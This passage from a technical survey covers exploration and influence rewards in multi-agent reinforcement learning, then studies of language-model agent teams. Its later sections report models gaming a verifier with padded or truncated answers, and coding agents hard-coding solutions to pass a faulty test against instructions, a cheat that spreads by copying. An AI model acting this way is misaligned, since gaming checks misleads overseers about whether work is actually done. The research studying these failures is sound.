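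The combined bonus did best or tied for best in every column. It is computed by a network that predicts both the agent's own next observation and those of all the agents. When Delos Reyes and colleagues kept this network but rewarded only the error in predicting the agent's own observation, two agents with the same landmark scored 0.42, compared with 0.80 when a simpler network computed the same reward. The design of the network can therefore matter as much as the reward formula. They tried only one exploration weight, so a smaller one might have avoided the losses.

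### How a bonus does harm

A bonus can distract a team permanently. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained two agents on a game with a safe option worth 9 and a risky option in which they gained 10 if their actions matched and lost 10 if they did not. In one test, the agents also received a bonus of 30 for failing to match. A mismatch then gave a net reward of 20, twice as much as a match, and the agents learned to mismatch. The bonus was deliberately bad, so the test shows that lasting distraction is possible but not how common it is.

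Teammates can also make familiar surroundings look new. If an agent stands still but can see the position of a teammate wandering over 900 cells, it receives 900 different observations, much like an agent watching static on a television. Son and colleagues found that measuring novelty from everything an agent observes worked worse than measuring it from the agent's own state. They attribute the difference to teammates' changing behaviour, but they did not test whether agents seek out this kind of noise, so that remains a conjecture.

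An agent can also learn to influence its teammates in ways that help nobody. In a comparison by Oh and colleagues, COIN, which rewards both curiosity and influence, scored below a standard learner with no intrinsic reward on two particle tasks and two combat tasks. In one chase, it scored 216 to the standard learner's 3,622. These scores do not show which bonus lowered COIN's performance. Oh and colleagues may also have tested a different method, because they describe COIN as having separate parts for exploring and exploiting, which does not match the original. The football test by Li, Kuang and colleagues is better evidence, because the influence bonus alone lowered the score. The mutual intrinsic reward's losses on some small maps may have a similar cause.

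Finally, one agent's exploration can spoil what another has learned. Suppose both agents have learned to choose A in the three-action game from the first section. If a bonus leads one of them to try other actions 30% of the time, the other's average reward for choosing A falls from 10 to 4. If the first agent explores even more, the other does better by abandoning A too. The bonus has then changed the behaviour of an agent that was not seeking novelty. That agent switches because A has become less rewarding, whereas cheating can spread among language-model agents through copying.

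Researchers often explain a collapse in team performance this way, but the evidence is indirect. Son and colleagues used a large exploration weight on a combat task and saw marines fight separately and die early. A more direct test would be to give the bonus to one agent and measure what its partner learns, but neither Son and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues report doing this.

### Adjusting the weight during training

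In May 2026, Oh and colleagues proposed changing the exploration weight as the team improves:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · σ(κ(R_target − R̄))

Here R̄ is a running average of the team's reward per episode, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The designer chooses R_target, the reward at which β is halfway between its limits, and κ, which sets how sharply β changes. In one task, β ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, R_target is 400 and κ is 0.01. β is then 0.50 when the average reward is −400, 0.30 when it is 400 and 0.10 when it is 1,000.

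Oh and colleagues prove that β settles at a single value if the team's reward does not change too steeply with β. With the settings above, the reward must change by less than 1,000 per unit of β. They check this condition numerically only for combat tasks, where rewards are below 1.

The method also gives each agent its own weight, h_i, so that agents with erratic bonuses explore less. It first calculates the quality of agent i's bonus from its mean μ_i and standard deviation s_i:

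q_i = μ_i² / (μ_i² + s_i²)

h_i = 1 + λ(q_i − 0.5), kept between h_min and 2

The setting λ controls how strongly quality affects the weight, and h_min is 0.1 in most tasks. Agent i then learns from the team reward plus β · h_i · r_i,int. Suppose two agents have bonuses that both average 1, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other of 2. Their quality scores are 0.8 and 0.2. If λ is 3, their weights are 1.9 and 0.1, so the steadier agent's bonus is weighted 19 times as heavily.

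The steadiness of a bonus is an imperfect measure of its usefulness. A bonus of 1 at every step has the highest possible quality, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Some variation may come from teammates doing something important. When eight agents had to pass through a narrow corridor, bonuses were steady for agents in open space but erratic for those at the bottleneck, because teammates got in their way. The method therefore discourages exploration by the agents that most need to coordinate. This may prevent collisions, but in a door puzzle it could also discourage the agent waiting to go through the door.

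The bonus itself is based on successor distance, which measures how hard it is to get from state x to state y:

d(x, y) = ln [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

Here p(y | x) is the probability that an agent starting in x will be in y at a randomly chosen moment, with earlier moments more likely. If this probability is 0.5 when the agent starts in y and 0.05 when it starts in x, the distance from x to y is ln(0.5/0.05) = ln 10, or about 2.3. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart by this measure even if they are physically close. The bonus is the distance from the nearest state the agent visited earlier in the episode to its current state.

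### Seven benchmarks

Oh and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks, with ten random seeds for each. Two are particle tasks: the corridor and a chase with six predators and two prey. Two are battles in SMAX, a simplified remake of the StarCraft tasks. In the other three, each agent controls part of a walking robot. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Task | No intrinsic reward | Fixed β of 0.1 | Schedule only | Agent weights only | Both |
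|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | −20 | 190 |
| Chase | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 3,823 | 4,930 |
| Battle, 8 agents | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.476 | 0.591 |
| Battle, 27 agents | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,577 | 2,940 |
| Same robot, carrying a ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,342 | 1,846 |
| Two-legged robot | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,589 | 2,870 |

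The full method had the highest average in five tasks and was statistically tied with the best in the other two. But it beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin only in the chase. In the corridor, a fixed β of 0.1 was not significantly worse, although its results varied about three times as much.

The 27-agent battle is the clearest example of too large a β making a team's performance collapse. Without agent weights, the score fell below 0.2 with a fixed β of 0.3 and almost to zero with a β of 0.5. The schedule could not prevent this, because rewards in this task are so small that the formula keeps β near 0.4 throughout. Adding agent weights restored the score to 0.447, but a fixed β of 0.1 did just as well, so a smaller β would also have prevented the collapse.

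It is also unclear how much the schedule helped in the corridor. At the final average of 190, the formula gives a β of 0.46, close to the maximum. Oh and colleagues describe a run in which β fell almost to its minimum, but under the formula that would require a reward of about 800. When they raised R_target to 1,000, β should have stayed at 0.5, yet the team scored 198. Either the schedule contributed little or its reward is on a different scale from the published scores.

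When other bonuses replaced successor distance, the corridor score fell to −1,097 with visit counts, −1,297 with a bonus based on random behaviour and −1,626 with random network distillation. Oh and colleagues explain that these bonuses were about equally steady for all agents, so the agent weights had no effect. That cannot be the whole reason, because successor distance scored −552 even without agent weights. These tests also used five seeds and a smaller λ.

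Another test used the theoretically optimal way of dividing exploration among agents, which can cut an agent's bonus to zero. This method scored −55, compared with 190 for the simpler formula. Oh and colleagues call this a collapse caused by permanently silencing some agents, but the standard deviations were 560 and 224, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Exploring only when the task allows it

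As long as an agent learns from a weighted sum, enough novelty can make up for any loss on the task. EFXplorer, which Son and colleagues introduced in November 2026, instead treats the team's performance as a constraint. Two of its developers also worked on the scheduling method. EFXplorer solves

maximise Σ_i J_i,int(π) subject to J_team(π) ≥ J_team(π_old)

where J_i,int is agent i's expected intrinsic reward, J_team is the expected team reward, π is the new joint policy and π_old is the previous one.

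Son and colleagues rewrite the problem in epigraph form, a standard technique that turns the quantity to maximise into a second constraint. Each agent has a number z_i and must earn at least that much intrinsic reward. Training then raises z_i as far as the first constraint allows. Son and colleagues call z_i an exploration budget, but it works as a target, not a spending limit. Each round of training has four steps:

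1. The agents play a batch of episodes.
2. For each action, the program estimates the task advantage, which is how much better the action is for the team than the old policy's average. It also estimates the surplus, which is the intrinsic reward the agent can still expect minus the amount it needs to meet its target.
3. If the task advantage is the smaller number, the agent learns from the task. Otherwise, it learns from novelty.
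4. Among episodes in which the team beat its recent standard, the program finds the one with the most intrinsic reward. It moves each z_i part of the way towards what agent i earned in that episode.

Suppose an action lowers the team's expected reward by 0.2 and raises the agent's expected intrinsic reward by 0.5. With a β of 1, the sum is 0.3, so ordinary training encourages the action. If the agent is already ahead of its target, EFXplorer uses only the −0.2 and discourages the action. An action that lowers the team's immediate reward can still have a positive task advantage if it raises later rewards enough.

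In theory, the team's performance cannot fall if every action it takes has a task advantage of at least zero. In practice, neural networks estimate the advantages using data from the old policy. Son and colleagues bound the error from using old data, and their bound grows with the number of agents and the size of each policy change. With eight agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and policy changes of up to 1%, the bound allows an error of about 32 times the largest task advantage. The constraint therefore guides learning but does not guarantee that performance will not fall.

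Son and colleagues tested EFXplorer on SMAX battles, particle tasks and VMAS, a physics simulator in which teams push, balance or spin objects. The main comparisons used five seeds. EFXplorer generally did better than standard learners, COIN and Bettini and colleagues' method, which holds diversity at a chosen level.

EFXplorer's largest quantified advantage was in a battle of five marines against six. On a scale where a random team scores 0 and a reference team scores 1, EFXplorer reached 0.80 and won 60% of battles. Teams with a fixed β of 0.1 or 1 scored about 0.3. When EFXplorer's marines attacked, they matched or outnumbered the enemies in range 80% of the time, compared with 30% and 22% for the other two teams. Marines with the smaller β rarely discovered how to retreat and shoot, and those with the larger β split up.

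Changing the targets during training also helped. When four agents had to push a heavy package, EFXplorer scored 1.07 with changing targets and 0.80 when the targets stayed at their initial values. In the wheel-turning task, it scored 1.01 with changing targets and 0.96 with fixed ones.

A fixed β is easy to tune in some tasks, however. Son and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 1, and the scores averaged 0.99 on the chase and 1.00 on the wheel. EFXplorer averaged 1.00 on both tasks over five settings of its own. But in the corridor, a β of 0.1 worked well, while 0.02 and 1 did not. EFXplorer also has a setting for how quickly the targets change, which Son and colleagues set between 0.1 and 0.7 depending on the task. Training EFXplorer took about 1.7 times as long as training the underlying method, MAPPO.

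### Rewards that preserve the equilibria

An older approach designs the bonus so that agents cannot gain by collecting it repeatedly. Potential-based reward shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays an agent for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that γ is 1 and that the potential is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut. The agent earns 1 for opening the door and loses 1 when it shuts. Standing on the switch for another 50 steps earns nothing more.

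The potential must be zero at the end of the episode, or the agent could gain by choosing where to finish. Over a whole episode, the potentials then cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total bonus is therefore the same whatever the agent does, so its best policy for any fixed behaviour by its teammates does not change. Devlin and Kudenko use this to prove that potential-based rewards preserve the game's Nash equilibria, the joint policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

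The rewards can still change which equilibrium the agents find. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the matching game 100 times. Without shaping, the agents learned the best outcome, worth 10, in 72% of runs. A potential that encouraged matching raised this to 100%, while one that encouraged mismatching lowered it to zero. With the mismatching potential, the agents settled on the safe option worth 9, because mismatching is not an equilibrium. The guarantee would be less reassuring in the three-action game, where both agents choosing B is an equilibrium that scores 5 instead of 10.

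Most novelty rewards are not potential-based because they only add reward. For example, an agent that receives 1/n for entering a cell loses nothing when it leaves. NovelD, from the door experiments, subtracts the previous step's novelty, but its reward never falls below zero. If novelty goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, NovelD's rewards total up to 1, while potential-based rewards total 0 when γ is 1.

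In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) prove that the guarantee also holds for potentials that change during training, as novelty does, provided that when the agent leaves a state, the program subtracts the value the state had when the agent arrived. Suppose an agent enters a cell when the cell's novelty is 1 and leaves after it has dropped to 0.5. If the program subtracts only 0.5, the agent keeps the other 0.5 and can gain from the visit.

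Influence rewards usually fail for the same reason, since an agent keeps the reward it gets for each effect on a teammate. Influence rewards also depend on the agent's action and its teammates' policies, whereas Φ in the basic formula depends only on the state.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, avoid these limits by letting an agent collect any bonus during an episode and subtracting the total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. Another version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. It therefore doesn't cover MACE's hindsight reward in door puzzles, because what B finds after a given step depends on whether A stays on the switch.

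These guarantees may not hold during ordinary training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines how stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalisation affect them. For example, if normalisation divides a bonus of 5 by 1 and the later deduction of 5 by 2, the agent keeps 2.5.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to reduce β to zero before training ends. The agents then finish by learning from the task alone, but they may not have found the task's reward by then. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested fading and both ways of taking the bonus back on the single-agent game *Montezuma's Revenge*. None did better than plain random network distillation, even though that method's bonus can change the best policy. Results did improve with a correction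 that adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which action looks best for the task. EFXplorer is likewise meant to restrict novelty only when it conflicts with the task.

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | Reduces β to zero over time | May end before the team finds the reward |
| Return-based schedule | Reduces β as the team improves | Can stop exploration at a mediocre score if R_target is too low |
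| Agent weights | Reduce erratic bonuses | Can restrain agents that depend on teammates |
| Constraint | Tries to protect the team reward | Relies on estimated task advantages |
| Potential-based shaping | Takes every bonus back | Can leave the team in a poor equilibrium |

The best choice depends on whether the team already earns some reward. EFXplorer seems suited to tasks that reward progress, as the particle and VMAS tasks do. In a door puzzle that rewards only success, every early episode scores zero. If the recent standard is also zero, none of these episodes can beat it, so the exploration targets do not rise. The return-based schedule would keep β near its maximum, provided R_target is well above zero on the scale set by κ. This would give the agents more time to find the goal, but it would not reward an agent for holding the door.

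Oh et al. and Son et al. tested their remedies with bonuses for each agent's own novelty. It is still unknown whether these remedies would prevent harm when the bonuses reward influence or a teammate's discoveries.

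## Studies of language-model agents: rewarded persuasion and the spread of cheating

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly start with random actions and must find rewards by chance. A language model can already solve many of the problems researchers give it, and it can read a teammate's whole argument. This makes it easier for agents to share both discoveries and mistakes.

### Training models to discuss

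In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve problems together. Each model first answers alone, then on each later turn reads everyone's answers and writes a new one. A majority vote decides the team's final answer. A verifier model estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and the agents learn from its scores.

Park and colleagues define a reward that also depends on what happens after an answer. For agent a's answer on turn t, it is

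R = [ V_a,t + Σ_{t′>t} γ^(t′−t) · V̄_t′ ] / Σ_{t′≥t} γ^(t′−t)

Here V_a,t is the verifier's score for the answer, V̄_t′ is the average score of all agents' answers on a later turn t′, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose there are two turns and γ is 1. An answer that scores 0.2 receives a reward of 0.5 if the team then averages 0.8, while an answer that scores 0.6 receives 0.45 if the team then averages 0.3. The formula doesn't compare the team's later scores with what they would have been without the agent's answer, so an agent benefits when its teammates improve, whether or not it helped them.

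It is unclear whether this reward produced the published results. The training settings mention a "cumulative" reward, which the paper defines as counting only the agent's own later scores.

A simple game shows why the models train together. On each of two turns, an agent can use a conventional approach worth 0.6 or try an exploratory idea worth 0.4. If both agents explore on the first turn, each earns 1 on the second. Exploring is worthwhile only if the partner explores at least half the time, so an agent that trains with a fixed, mostly uncooperative partner will learn not to explore, much as agents learn to avoid A in the three-action game.

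The main tasks were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ANLI, in which agents judge whether a statement follows from a passage. The table shows the accuracy of three-agent teams on the task they had not trained on. Training affected only the second and third turns.

| Test | Models | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
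| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| ANLI | Trained on GSM8K | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

The trained team finished 8 percentage points ahead of the untrained team in maths, but nearly half of that gap arose because the untrained team got worse. The gap on ANLI was about 4 points, which could be partly due to chance with 1,200 questions. Trained models that answered without seeing a discussion did about as well as untrained ones, so the training seems to have improved how they use one another's answers. When Park and colleagues instead trained a model to copy 1,280 of the best discussions, its third-turn accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11 points.

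### What stops persuasion towards a wrong answer

An agent receives the social influence reward for any change it causes in a teammate's decision. Park and colleagues instead tested bonuses that depend on the direction of the change. An agent receives a bonus when it corrects its own answer, or when the majority moves from a wrong answer to the right one. It receives an equal penalty when either change is from right to wrong.

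The next table shows net corrections, the share of changes from wrong to right minus the share from right to wrong. These figures are recalculated from the published rates because the paper's totals contain an arithmetic error and two column labels appear to be swapped. The third row also assumes that a rate printed as 0.0686 should be 0.0069.

| What the bonus rewards | No bonus | Bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|
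| Adopting the right answer when the majority has it | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| Finding the right answer when the majority is wrong | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Correcting the majority after giving the right answer | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Correcting the majority after giving a wrong but useful answer | −2.3% | −2.0% |

Only the bonus for adopting a correct majority answer had much effect. According to the paper's text, rewarding correct persuasion slightly worsened results, but the recalculated figure rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is too small a change to show whether the reward helped or hurt.

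The last row shows how often wrong answers mislead a team. When an agent was wrong, the majority switched from right to wrong in 4.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 2.3%. With the bonus, which also penalises harmful changes, these rates fell to 3.6% and 1.6%, so the agents misled one another less often but also prompted fewer corrections.

The verifier probably gives more protection than the bonuses do. It judges answers correctly 91% of the time on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI. The agents see its score beside every answer, so they can favour a high-scoring answer without working out whose argument is better. Park and colleagues do not report how well a team would do by choosing the highest-scoring answer without discussion.

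This protection fails when the verifier is wrong, and the models learned to exploit its errors. Some wrote very short answers, padded answers to the required length with meaningless text, or added stray symbols after the final answer. Park and colleagues added penalties and an extra check on the reasoning, which made these tricks much less common.

*Compositional RL* (2026) found that untrained models pushed a system towards a wrong answer even when they were individually correct. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes free-riding by "lazy agents" that contribute little. It attributes this to the training formula and counters it with a measure of causal influence.

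### Copies that train on different data

Discussion helps little if all the models make the same mistake. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) try to keep models different without rewarding difference. They start with identical copies of one model. Three copies write first answers, and three others, acting as critics, revise them after reading a summary of the others' answers. The final majority answer is treated as correct, so the method needs no answer key, but the copies are also trained on any mistake the majority makes.

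Each copy trains only on its own work. The copies that write first answers train on whichever of their answers match the majority's final answer. The critics train on discussions in which they ended up agreeing with the majority, including some that began with a wrong answer. Differences between copies can therefore grow with each round of training.

On 500 competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five with the model Phi-3, and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. When Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model on the answers instead, its accuracy stopped improving after one round and then fell.

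The difference in meaning between answers, one measure of diversity, held steady with separate copies and shrank with the single model. The share of agents that disagreed with the majority followed the same pattern, though this measure also counts simple errors as diversity. Critics also assigned increasingly low probabilities to one another's answers, which suggests that their ways of reasoning were becoming less alike.

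Accuracy and diversity rose together, but that does not show one caused the other. After one round, Phi-3 scored 56.6% without the critics, while a single trained model debating copies of itself scored 56.8%. With the three other models tested, the team without critics also did no better than the single model on these problems. The early gains therefore seem to depend on the critics. Subramaniam and colleagues did not report a five-round test without critics, which would better show whether diversity prevents the later decline.

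### Rewarding models for reasoning differently

In *CORE*, Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026) directly reward difference between models. Two models each try a problem twice. If either succeeds, its reasoning, without the final answer, becomes a hint for a further attempt. A model that failed at first earns a bonus if it succeeds with the hint.

A team gains from a second model only if that model solves problems the first one misses. If each solves 70% of problems and they fail on the same ones, the team solves 70%. If their failures are independent, at least one of them solves 91%. Mishra and colleagues therefore add a small diversity reward:

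r = 0.1 · q · max(d − δ, 0)

Here d is the distance between a model's solution and its partner's most similar one, based on the meaning of the text and the operations used. The model gets no reward if d is below δ. The factor q is 1 if the partner has a good enough answer and 0 otherwise. With d at 0.65 and δ at 0.15, the reward is 0.05, compared with at least 1 for a correct answer. As written, q depends only on the partner's answers, so a wrong solution can also earn the reward for being different, though the reward's small weight limits the harm.

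The table shows the share of problems that at least one of two small models solved, with two attempts each. MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Training | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| No reward for differing from the partner | 89.9% | 77.4% | 74.6% |
| No hints | 88.9% | 74.8% | 72.2% |

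Removing the diversity reward lowered all three scores, but removing the hints lowered them more. The tests had 2,500, 193 and 90 questions, so the diversity reward added about 55 correct answers on MATH, four on AIME and two on GPQA. Only the MATH gain is clearly too large to come from a few lucky answers.

These scores assume that someone can always recognise the correct answer. On AIME, Mishra and colleagues also tested a team of three models that chose its answer by majority vote. The team scored 81.2%, compared with 78.5% for the best single model and 82.6% with perfect selection. Majority voting therefore kept most of the benefit, at least on this small test.

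When a task has no correct answer to constrain the models' responses, a diversity reward can encourage superficial variety. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) rewarded agents for responses that differed in meaning from each other's and from earlier responses. Measured diversity rose, but the text showed signs of repeated words and patterns. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses one model in several roles and makes its diversity reward depend on quality.

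### How one cheat spreads

Agents can also share ways to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

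The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, each one session of a model. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna accounts for four-fifths of the agents. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of every member's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

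Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave no example of cheating, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who worked without it.

An accepted cheat gives other agents both apparent permission and a working method. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it 96% of the time when it was labelled as accepted, and 68% of the time when the label added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Seeing a method can therefore be enough to lead agents to cheat, even without apparent permission. The method need not come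 from a teammate, because 72 of 84 agents reused an accepted cheat that the record presented as their own earlier attempt.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of neighbours, because some problems are easier to cheat on and neighbours worked on the same one. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence of causation.

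Agents did not always keep cheating on later problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Warnings helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

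These results show why rewarding influence alone is risky. Suppose an agent shows a teammate a cheat half the time and honest work the other half, and the teammate then cheats with probability 0.94 after seeing the cheat and 0.04 after seeing honest work. The social influence reward would be about 0.48 for showing the cheat and 0.51 for showing honest work, so it would hardly distinguish between them. A bonus for correct persuasion would favour the cheat if passing the faulty test counted as correct.

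Vaid did not test such rewards, however. The agents were released models with fixed weights, and they received no training for exploration or influence during the experiments. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The study shows that influence between agents can spread bad discoveries as well as good ones, but it does not show that exploration rewards cause cheating.

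Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that training can produce the first agent to cheat. They trained coding agents that had information about how to exploit the grading, and this training made them cheat more. Even agents based on small models then induced stronger models to cheat. The cheating could also lead a system to send more tasks to the agents responsible.
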